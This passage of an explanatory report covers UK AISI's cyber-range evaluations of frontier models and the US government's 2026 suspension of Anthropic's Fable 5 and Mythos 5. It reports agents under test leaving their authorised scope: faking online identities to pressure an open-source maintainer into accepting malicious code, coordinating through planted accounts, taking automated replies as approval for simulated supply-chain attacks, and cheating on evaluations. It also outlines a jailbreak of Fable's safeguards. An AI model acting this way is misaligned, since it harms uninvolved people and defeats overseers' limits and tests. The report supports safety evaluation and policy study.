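An average like this depends on where the hard steps are. If the steps largely follow one another, a model that gets stuck at step 16 scores 16 even if it could have done the rest. Similarly, Mythos Preview failed AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which centres on operational technology, the computers that run industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the office part of the network, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial systems.

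The range was also an easy target because it had no active defenders and lacked common defensive software, and the scoring did not penalise actions that would have set off alarms. The testers had directed the model to attack and given it access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone had given it network access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. AISI also expected that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to tell the best models apart.

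### What ten attempts can settle

In May 2026 AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten. The paper warned that later versions of the same model can noticeably change the estimate of what it can do.

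Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a success rate. The 95% confidence interval, calculated with the same Wilson method as for the 2024 scores, is about 11% to 60% for three successes in ten and about 31% to 83% for six in ten. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at The Last Ones and had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, chance alone would split the nine at least as unevenly as six to three about 37% of the time. AISI would need about 42 attempts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%.

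The six-to-three result is therefore weak evidence that the newer version is better. The newer version also finished Cooling Tower, which the earlier version never did, and this makes a real improvement more likely.

The April result has the same weakness. Two equally good models would show a gap at least as wide as three completions to none about one time in five by chance. The averages of 22 steps for Mythos Preview and 16 for Opus 4.6 are better evidence that Mythos Preview was ahead, because they also count partial successes. GPT-5.5 and the earlier Mythos Preview each finished in three of ten attempts, but their true success rates could be far apart.

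Even a true success rate of 30% is dangerous because an attacker can keep trying. Five independent attempts would succeed at least once about 83% of the time, or about 44% of the time if the true rate were 11%, the bottom of the interval. These figures assume that failed attempts alert nobody, which is true of an undefended range but not of a company with a good security team.

### From eight months to 4.7

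AISI also measures how fast models are improving, using a "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete with 80% reliability. It estimates this from each model's results on its capture-the-flag suite, where a task's length is the time a human expert would need. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

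In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, which is growth by a factor of about 2.8 a year. By February 2026 it estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, a factor of about 5.9 a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and in May AISI said it was unclear whether they marked a new, faster trend or an isolated jump.

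A revision this large within three months suggests that any single estimate of the doubling time is provisional. When AISI recalculated its estimate leaving out one model at a time, the result stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, far below the earlier estimate of eight months. This check shows only how much the estimate depends on any single model, and does not account for errors in the task lengths or a change in the pace of progress.

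The suite also had only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth every time once AISI lifted the token limit. Scores this high don't show how reliability would fall on longer tasks, so they set a lower bound on the two models' horizons but give little indication of the upper bound.

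AISI found some support for its trend in data from METR, an American research non-profit that measures time horizons for software tasks. AISI calculated from this data that the time horizons had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. METR uses different tasks, so one badly estimated set of task lengths is unlikely to have produced both trends.

### Why a cheap test understates a model

AISI had limited each model to 2.5 million tokens per task in its time-horizon estimates so that it could compare results over several years. In May it acknowledged that this limit understated what the newest models could do. In July it published *More compute, more capability*, a study of how large the understatement was in cybersecurity, software, mathematics, academic questions and healthcare.

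A tester can use more tokens on one long attempt, which lets the model explore and correct its mistakes, or on several shorter attempts, which raise the chance that at least one succeeds. AISI increased the token budget in steps and recorded what each model could do at each level.

| Tokens per task or attempt | What AISI found in its cyber tests |
|---|---|
| 2.5 million | A time horizon of roughly 2 hours for the leading models |
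| 10 million or more | About 8% of tasks solved only from this level up |
| 30 million | The least with which any model finished The Last Ones |
| 50 million | A time horizon of roughly 14 hours for the leading models |
| 100 million or more | Still higher scores for the latest models |

AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week's work billions. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these reveal the most dangerous abilities. A model that fails one may have had the skill but run out of tokens.

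Newer models also gain more from a larger token budget than older ones, so tests run under the limit understate models' abilities by more each year. Among models released over the previous year, time horizons grew about 60% faster with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If the same correction applied to the doubling time of 4.7 months, which covers a somewhat different period, the true figure would be about three months.

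The hours in the table are uncertain. The 14-hour horizon is longer than any task in the suite in May, so it is an extrapolation unless AISI had since added longer tasks. The two-hour horizon at 2.5 million tokens is hard to reconcile with the May report, in which Mythos Preview solved every one of the longest tasks within that limit. The July study may have used a different fit or an average of leading models. The ratio between the horizons at the two budgets looks more reliable than either horizon. The larger budget multiplied the leading models' horizon by about seven, and one recent model's by about six, from 40 minutes to four hours.

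More computing does not help on every task. On a set of healthcare questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. Gains seem largest on tasks such as hacking, where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program. In March 2026 the AI Security Institute and Irregular, a security company, noted that too high a budget uses tokens that add nothing to the estimate.

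If a model's score is still rising when a test stops, the score is a lower bound. This was true of AISI's own April result, because Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens. AISI now tests leading models at several token budgets and is trying to work out how to tell when more tokens no longer improve the score.

### The runs that reached real people

On 4 August 2026, AISI disclosed that models under test had acted against real people and organisations on the internet. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had been comparing an existing cyber range with a new one in 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions outside the limits of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

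In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public open-source project. It created false online identities and used them to pressure the volunteer in charge. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI thought the deception was a by-product of pursuing a difficult task.

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%). These rates are less informative than they look, because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. Most of the out-of-bounds actions came from one agent's sustained effort. AISI was unsure whether or when the agent recognised that it was acting in the real world.

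AISI's own choices made the incident possible:

- It had given the agents open internet access on purpose, so that they could download tools as a human attacker would.
- It had no system watching the runs as they happened. Its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff shut everything down within an hour.
- In some runs its instructions were faulty and implied, wrongly, that the task had no solution within the permitted limits.
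- It had not told the agents how they could and could not use the internet.

The faulty instructions do not fully explain why agents went out of bounds, because some did so even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. OpenAI noted that the instructions named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope. An agent could therefore have worked out the boundary, though a rule about the internet would have left less to interpretation.

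Open internet access had been common practice in such tests, and AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier, weaker models. It admitted that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. Two earlier incidents had given it some reason to do so. In April, AISI reported that an agent it ran inside its own research system had identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it, despite precautions. On 16 July, nine days before AISI's first affected run, the software platform Hugging Face disclosed a break-in by autonomous agents, which OpenAI later traced to one of its own cyber tests.

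Others made comparable mistakes. Anthropic found four incidents in cyber tests that one outside partner had built for it. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. A second outside tester reported similar cases on the same day as AISI, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

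The incident complicates the case for deep access. Models with their safeguards switched off are the most dangerous to run with weak containment, so a company that supplies one now has to consider the tester's security as well as its skill. AISI's response should help its case. It published an account of the incident within a week and began reviewing its past tests for similar behaviour. It also planned an independent review by METR, live monitoring, tighter network controls and a check that each task can be solved by the intended route.

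### GPT-6 Astra in a simulated internet

AISI next tested what OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would do without being told to. Before the model's release, AISI gave it cyber tasks like those in the July runs, but this time other AI models simulated the whole environment, including the internet, so no action reached a real system. AISI again switched off the filters that block hacking. Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026).

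Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on the simulated software supply chain, the outside code that programs depend on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. The rates for Astra and Sol are consistent with 14 and 3 attacks in 48 runs each. If those were the counts, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 18% to 43% for Astra and 2% to 17% for Sol, so the difference is probably real.

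AISI then rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated internet targets, so clearer instructions would not have been a sufficient precaution in July, at least with a model like this one. Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, and an automatic reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its written reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A real operator who relied on automatic replies would have the same problem.

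AISI named "simulation awareness" as the main limitation of these results, because a model that recognises it is being tested may behave better or worse than it would outside the test.

OpenAI's own tests gave the opposite ranking. OpenAI wrote in Astra's system card that the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, as quoted in Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Socket, which sells protection against supply-chain attacks, pointed out that the announcement omitted the independent findings, although the system card described them.

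Both rankings may be correct for the situations they cover. AISI based its scenarios on recent incidents, so it was looking for one particular failure where it was most likely to occur. A model may keep to its limits in most work and still break them in a hard hacking task with an apparent way out through the internet. But a company can choose which true results to announce, and OpenAI chose its own. Without AISI's test, a customer reading about Astra would have had no reason to doubt the 0%.

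### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from its hardest range so far, "Zero Energy". It had spent five months building the range and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped to build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre helped to review its security design. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no planted route to full control, so a model has to find a weakness that the designers did not know about. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives this as the purpose of the range.

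GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in all 12 runs. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs it completed, and that an unrelated infrastructure fault ended one more run early. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate above about 76%, which is much firmer evidence than three successes in ten runs.

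GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). With a limit of 50 million tokens, at least half of those successful runs would have failed. At about $168 each, all 12 runs cost about $2,000, far less than the five months of expert work. AISI will have to do more of that work before it can tell the next generation of leading models apart. When the Institute for Progress estimated the American centre's costs, it assumed that most tests would last for many years.

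Help Net Security also lists the limits AISI stated. The network was small and had no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks today. It ran automatic protection software, but no security staff or AI system responded to alarms. AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in defences for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest security updates.

Another set-up error, a fault in the range's router, let the models reach protected internal systems directly, without first breaking into the outer machines. They had no login details, but they started further inside the network than AISI had intended. The result therefore shows what the models can do once inside a hardened network, but not whether they can get in. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

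This error, unlike the one in July, endangered nobody. Mathur quotes AISI's statement that it ran every test with the internet off, so it had made the most important change to its practice. AISI published both mistakes itself, but two faulty set-ups in five months suggest that it has trouble checking its ranges as fast as it builds them. A tester with less money would probably have more trouble.

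### Comparison, floor or verdict

AISI's cyber tests can compare models that face the same range with the same budget and enough attempts. The Zero Energy results are enough to compare the two Astra models with GPT-5.6 Sol, because the gap is between completing every run and completing none. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 each completed three of ten attempts, and ten is too few to show a small difference between them, though AISI's larger suite of short tasks can detect smaller differences. AISI has used such comparisons to estimate how far downloadable models trail closed ones, and its latest estimate is four to seven months.

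A success also shows a minimum level of ability. Engadget quotes AISI's view that the Astra models' abilities "likely exceed" what it reported, and the budget study gives good reason to think so. But a success shows this minimum only if the model used the skill the test was meant to measure, and a model that finds an answer through a flaw in the test may have used a different one. In July AISI reported cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. The minimum also applies only under the test's conditions, so the Zero Energy result covers gaining a foothold in a hardened network that nobody was defending.

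The ranges test models with their safeguards off, whereas the public gets them with safeguards on. The harm a model does also depends on who uses it and how well the victims defend themselves, so the results do not establish how safe the models are. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre said that the Zero Energy results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he still urged companies to act, because the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

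Sceptics of the danger argue, according to the research group Epoch AI, that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several cyber benchmarks and yet no catastrophe followed its release. This is a fair objection to treating a cyber-range result as a forecast. It is weaker evidence that the ability is harmless, because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with safeguards, and serious attackers may take months to use a new tool or may never be caught.

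A good result in a conduct test is reassuring only about the failures the testers looked for. AISI built its Astra scenarios from what had gone wrong before. In its report on the results, quoted by Help Net Security, AISI called spotting failures that no earlier model had shown "an urgent and open technical question".

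## Washington's handling of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models

The hacking ability that AISI measured in Mythos Preview also alarmed US officials. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to force two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline for more than two weeks. CAISI, as the American centre was then called, seems to have tested the model only days earlier, but accounts differ on how much its work influenced the decision.

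### From the first alarm to the June order

When Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April, it gave the model to only 12 launch partners, all American technology and finance companies, so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own software before attackers did. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts that Anthropic later added about 40 software companies in consultation with US security agencies. The company was also in open conflict with the administration. It had wanted a Pentagon contract to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the administration had responded by telling federal agencies to stop using its models.

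By 17 April Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Both sides wanted to keep the Pentagon dispute separate from Mythos, according to Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026). Bessent led the government's response rather than CAISI, which changed directors that month. He did so largely because he feared attacks on the financial system.

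In early May the centre's role seemed to be growing. It signed new testing agreements, and its director, Chris Fall, said in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) that they would help it expand its work "at a critical moment". But a draft executive order that Politico published on 22 May gave the main testing work to other agencies. The draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a new model, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14, and left the Commerce Secretary off the list of officials to consult. The order President Trump signed on 2 June cut the limit to 30 days and added the Commerce Secretary to the list. In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the lobbying firm BGR called these the two notable changes. The rest was nearly identical to the leaked draft, as Pompilio noted in *White House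 Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026).

### What the order gave each agency

Most of the work went to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign signals intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks. The tasks below come from *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), as published in the Federal Register.

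| Body | Task | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Form a clearinghouse that finds software flaws, checks them and coordinates repairs | 2 July |
| CISA | Issue binding instructions for civilian federal systems, and help local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and utilities get security tools | 2 July |
| Treasury, NSA and CISA together | Develop a classified test of models' hacking ability and a voluntary framework for early access | 1 August |
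| Director of the NSA | Decide when a model counts as a "covered frontier model" | 1 August |
| Commerce, through NIST | Advise on the classified test and the framework | 1 August |

Under the framework, a developer could ask the government whether a model in development was powerful enough to count as "covered". The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners.

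The order does not name CAISI. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, advises on the test and the framework, but the Commerce Department is not among the bodies that the NSA's director must consult about which models count as covered. This was a loss for CAISI, which the administration had called industry's main point of contact for testing. The loss was limited to testing for hacking, because the order does not cover testing for biological or chemical weapons. The order also left CAISI's own agreements with companies in place.

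The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* linked the division of work to officials who wanted security matters to stay with the traditional security agencies. Their case was reasonable, since the NSA employs hackers, handles secrets daily and knows what foreign states can already do. But the order provided no new money, and the Congressional Research Service pointed out that it left unclear which organisations would do the technical work. CAISI's staff might therefore end up running tests that other agencies were formally responsible for.

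The order also states that its section on new models does not authorise a compulsory licence or approval before release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used different powers to impose something very close to a licence.

### The instruction to stop publishing

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies put the June order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed the report. Putting the order into effect is the closest thing to an official reason for the pause on record, and no official appears to have defended the decision publicly.

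Such a pause makes some sense for American models. If the government is about to keep its test of models' hacking ability secret, public reports from another agency could reveal which models hackers should try to misuse and roughly how capable those models are. The argument is much weaker for Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can already download and test.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, pressed this second point in a letter of 26 June to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Budd (2026) praised CAISI for publishing the security weaknesses of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had helped businesses avoid them, and argued that open findings help private researchers build better tests. He did not object to the NSA's new role, and asked only that CAISI work alongside it and publish "to the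 extent possible". His office released the letter on 30 June under a headline calling on CAISI to resume publishing. No reply from either official appears to be public.

It is not clear whether the pause has ended. The reported reason for it should have lapsed by 1 August, the order's last deadline for the new testing arrangements. The centre has also assessed the Chinese model GLM-5.2, which came out in June, suggesting that the pause either did not cover such models or did not last for them. There is no similar sign that the centre has resumed public reports on American models, so nearly everything known about CAISI's part in the events that followed comes from Anthropic, unnamed officials and the press.

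### From launch to suspension in three days

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, the day of the Journal's report. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong protections against misuse for hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted partners.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch, and none of them found a universal jailbreak. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the launch date several times and that the government had not objected.

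Transformer believed that CAISI had tested the model days before it went offline. Since the model was public for only three days, this probably refers to testing before the launch. Transformer also reported that someone had briefed Fall on the model's abilities.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, were testing Fable 5 in the week of its launch. They found a way of wording requests that got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about another subject, and they sent him to Bessent. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, he told Bessent that the abilities of all the leading models worried him, not just Anthropic's. At least five other companies called officials that evening or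 the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

On 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic says that at 1 p.m. they gave it 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a national security threat they did not describe. At 5.21 p.m. the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, requiring government approval before any foreign national could use either model, in the United States or abroad.

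The order worked as a ban because American export law treats giving a foreigner controlled technology as exporting it, even if that person is in California. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, and some of its own engineers were foreign. By about 10 p.m. it had shut both models down for everyone.

A US official told Axios that Lutnick acted at Trump's direction (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, which relays Politico's reconstruction, names seven officials who took part in at least some of the talks. They include Lutnick, Bessent, Cairncross and Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce under secretary, and none is from CAISI. This supports Transformer's conclusion that CAISI's tests had little influence on the suspension.

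### Whether the jailbreak justified it

Anthropic's strongest argument was that Amazon's technique had not unlocked any special capability. The company reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could write the same exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask. Other security experts made similar points in an open letter to the administration.

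Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but anyone with Amazon's report and a few publicly available models could check it. It shows that the examples in the report were harmless, but not that the same technique would fail on harder targets, where Fable's greater ability might matter. According to CyberScoop, officials reasoned that if American researchers could get past the safeguards within days, so could hostile states. They also objected to Anthropic's attitude. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), a senior official said the company's response had damaged the government's trust in it.

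The jailbreak was probably not the only reason. Some weeks before the launch, the government had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that would receive Mythos. The company then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that the NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. The White House had threatened controls about two weeks earlier over a foreign company's access, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), though a source close to Anthropic said the company had cut off the firm without any such threat. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) also reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had used Mythos.

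If these reports are right, part of the dispute was about who had access to Mythos, which a test of Fable's safeguards could not settle. CAISI could have told the president how hard Fable was to jailbreak, but it was poorly equipped to judge a Korean company's ties to Beijing.

### Where CAISI did have influence

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, and Fall held technical meetings with them and with officials the next day. The talks had stalled by Tuesday. According to Transformer, Bessent and Wiles then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access, while an official at the National Economic Council argued for terms that suited the industry better.

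The US official who spoke to Axios described a larger role for CAISI than any other account does. According to the official, Anthropic's engineers wanted to show that they had already solved the problem and were only refining the solution. CAISI and the NSA judged the changes inadequate, and Anthropic made more. The agency heads gradually approved the result. By this account, political officials imposed the controls and gave the final approval, but technical staff helped decide how much repair was enough.

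Anthropic gave a different account, writing that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that was their view of the old safeguards, it would undercut the case for suspending the model. The two accounts can both be true, because safeguards can be strong overall and still let one technique through. The official also stood to gain if the controls appeared to have forced an improvement, and Anthropic stood to gain if its product appeared safe from the start. CAISI could have settled the matter by publishing its results.

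The main repair was a new classifier trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases and passed blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. It also interrupted more harmless programming work than before. The repair met the government's demand, but it probably added little security, since weaker models could already do what Amazon's researchers had made Fable do.

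On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July. According to iTnews' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable and Mythos AI models*, the department reserved the right in Lutnick's letter to require a licence again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

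Those commitments go well beyond the 2024 testing agreements as NIST described them. Anthropic promised "designated government partners" earlier access to its most advanced models and to their safeguards. It also offered staff to work beside government testers, computing power for their research and prompt notice of serious jailbreaks. The dispute may therefore give American testers better access. But Anthropic did not specify that CAISI would be the partner, and it made the promises under some pressure, having just lost its main product for 18 days.

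### The delay to GPT-5.6

An administration official had told Axios on 13 June that other companies' models posed no comparable threat because none reached the level of Mythos, and that any model that did would have to go through the administration first. AISI's results made that threshold hard to apply. GPT-5.5 had completed a simulated attack on a company network as often as the first version of Mythos Preview, though the later version of Mythos Preview did better.

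OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, faced the same treatment. In late June the White House asked the company to limit it to a few partners that the government had approved. OpenAI complied but objected to this kind of government process becoming "the long-term default", as Gold reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced* (2026). Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to test and approve the model, according to an Axios report cited in Longer Ramblings' *Fables*. On 3 July GPT-5.6 was still on hold, and OpenAI's staff were holding daily technical discussions with the government. The company published the model's system card on 9 July.

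Nobody has reported what CAISI found or advised. Transformer again described it as marginal to the decision. Lutnick wanted approval from all the relevant agencies, which suggests that CAISI was at least one of the testers, although OpenAI's system card has no section on it. The delay was short, and the government obtained it by request, without a legal order. After what had happened to Anthropic, OpenAI had good reason to agree.

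The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* cites a Financial Times report from around the same time that the White House was speeding up work on a regular system for approving models, in which CAISI and the NSA would have a "crucial role". That system would have given CAISI a firmer place than the June order did. However, Fall resigned within weeks.

### The Super Intelligence Force

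In early October 2026 Trump created another body to work on the same questions, the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it from the White House. It has 120 days to recommend how the government should respond to advanced AI, so its recommendations should be due around early February 2027. Its subjects include cybersecurity, biosecurity, standards and how companies report breaches, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The administration may extend the force's work or hand it to another body.

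The Force's remit overlaps with nearly all of the centre's work. It could help the centre, because a temporary group with four months to report will need people who already know how to test models. As with the June order, the president has put an intelligence official in charge of a subject that once belonged mainly to a standards agency. Within days of the announcement, three of the centre's senior officials were reported to be moving to the White House. It is unclear whether they will work for the Force.

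### Lack of expertise or lack of authority

The best evidence that Washington lacked expertise comes from the afternoon of 12 June, when officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw a product without telling it what the danger was. They acted on a finding that some of Anthropic's weaker models could reproduce, as a few hours of testing would have shown. The White House had also been losing people who understood the technology. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that the AI adviser Sriram Krishnan and Cairncross's head of policy were about to leave, and that Cairncross and Bessent disagreed over who should handle AI. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) partly blamed the administration's "gutting of agencies" for the lack of trust in its ability to oversee AI.

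There is a stronger case that the problem was authority. CAISI and the NSA already employed people who could have made the comparison, and some of them had tested the model that month, but nothing obliged Lutnick or Bessent to ask them before acting. When officials did bring CAISI in during the following two weeks, its judgement apparently changed what Anthropic had to do. The government could take a product away from hundreds of millions of people with one letter, but it had no procedure for involving its own technical staff in that decision. The letter's legal basis was also doubtful. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Herrera and Nolan that it relied on powers never designed for publicly available AI services. Anthropic complied, and the controls ended, apparently without a court ruling on them.

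Nobody outside the government knows what CAISI found before the suspension, which weakens this argument. CAISI's results may have been reassuring and gone unheard, as Transformer's account could suggest, but they may equally have worried officials. The NSA may also have reached its own expert view that Mythos was too dangerous to spread. Worrying results or such an NSA view would have given the suspension more technical support than it seems to have had.

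There is also a good case for letting elected officials make the final decision, even if they follow expert advice only some of the time. Testers can estimate how many hours it takes to get past a model's safeguards, but they have no special standing to decide how much risk the country should accept, or how much it matters to keep allies supplied and American companies ahead of Chinese ones. Those are political choices, and voters can remove a president who makes them badly but not a team of specialists at NIST. Some Democrats also supported the government's action. The law firm Steptoe noted in *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* that Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona said he agreed with the administration.

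That case depends on voters being able to see what officials decided and why. The government did not publish its letter of 12 June, and by then it had told CAISI to stop publishing its reports. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a fair and open process based on technical facts. Trump and Lutnick could have kept the final decision and still put CAISI's assessment in writing before they acted, then published a summary afterwards. Requiring this would have delayed them by a day or two, during which Fable 5 would have stayed available to anyone who had learned Amazon's technique. On Anthropic's evidence, those people would have gained little that they could not already get from Claude Haiku 4.5.

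## Britain's loss and recovery of early access in autumn 2026

The Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, but the US government continued to influence who could use them. In September, AISI lacked early access to at least one leading American model. In October, the British government announced that AISI was testing the latest models, on terms that neither government has published.

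On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations that had both Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026). In late July AISI was still running Mythos 5 in its cyber tests, but the US government was taking more control over access. The partners it approved for Mythos 5 in late June were all American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). In August CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for the lists of trusted partners who get their most powerful models. The White House called the arrangement voluntary, but CNBC's two sources disagreed, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*.

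### Mythos 5.1

On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for approved partners. AISI did not get access. By 9 September the Financial Times had reported that Anthropic had declined to submit the model, and that British officials saw a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, described a fear in Britain that only Washington would review frontier models in future.

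AISI had already missed a pre-release test of an Anthropic model, Claude 3, in 2024, although IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* called the Mythos 5.1 case the first. The new refusal was more serious in one respect, because Mythos 5.1 had no public version that AISI could test instead, as it could with Claude 3 after its launch, when anyone could buy access. AISI also had a particular reason to want Mythos 5.1, because the previous model, Mythos 5, had taken most of the out-of-bounds actions in AISI's July tests.

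Anthropic may not have had a free choice. Its launch announcement described the model as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and said the company was working with the US government to extend access to more partners, including foreign ones, "as quickly as possible". The company was probably under some constraint if it had to coordinate with the government before adding foreign partners. The CNBC report also supports this reading. But Anthropic did not say publicly that officials had told it to leave AISI out, and it did not answer IT Pro's questions.

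### The letters between Parliament and AISI

Two House of Commons committees wrote to the government in the week after the launch. Neither mentioned Mythos 5.1, most likely because AISI's lack of access to it was not yet public.

Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote on 4 September to Kanishka Narayan, by then minister for AI and attending Cabinet. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had prompted her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked whether the government still thought the companies' voluntary commitments were enough or was considering legal requirements, and requested a reply by 18 September. It is unclear whether she received one.

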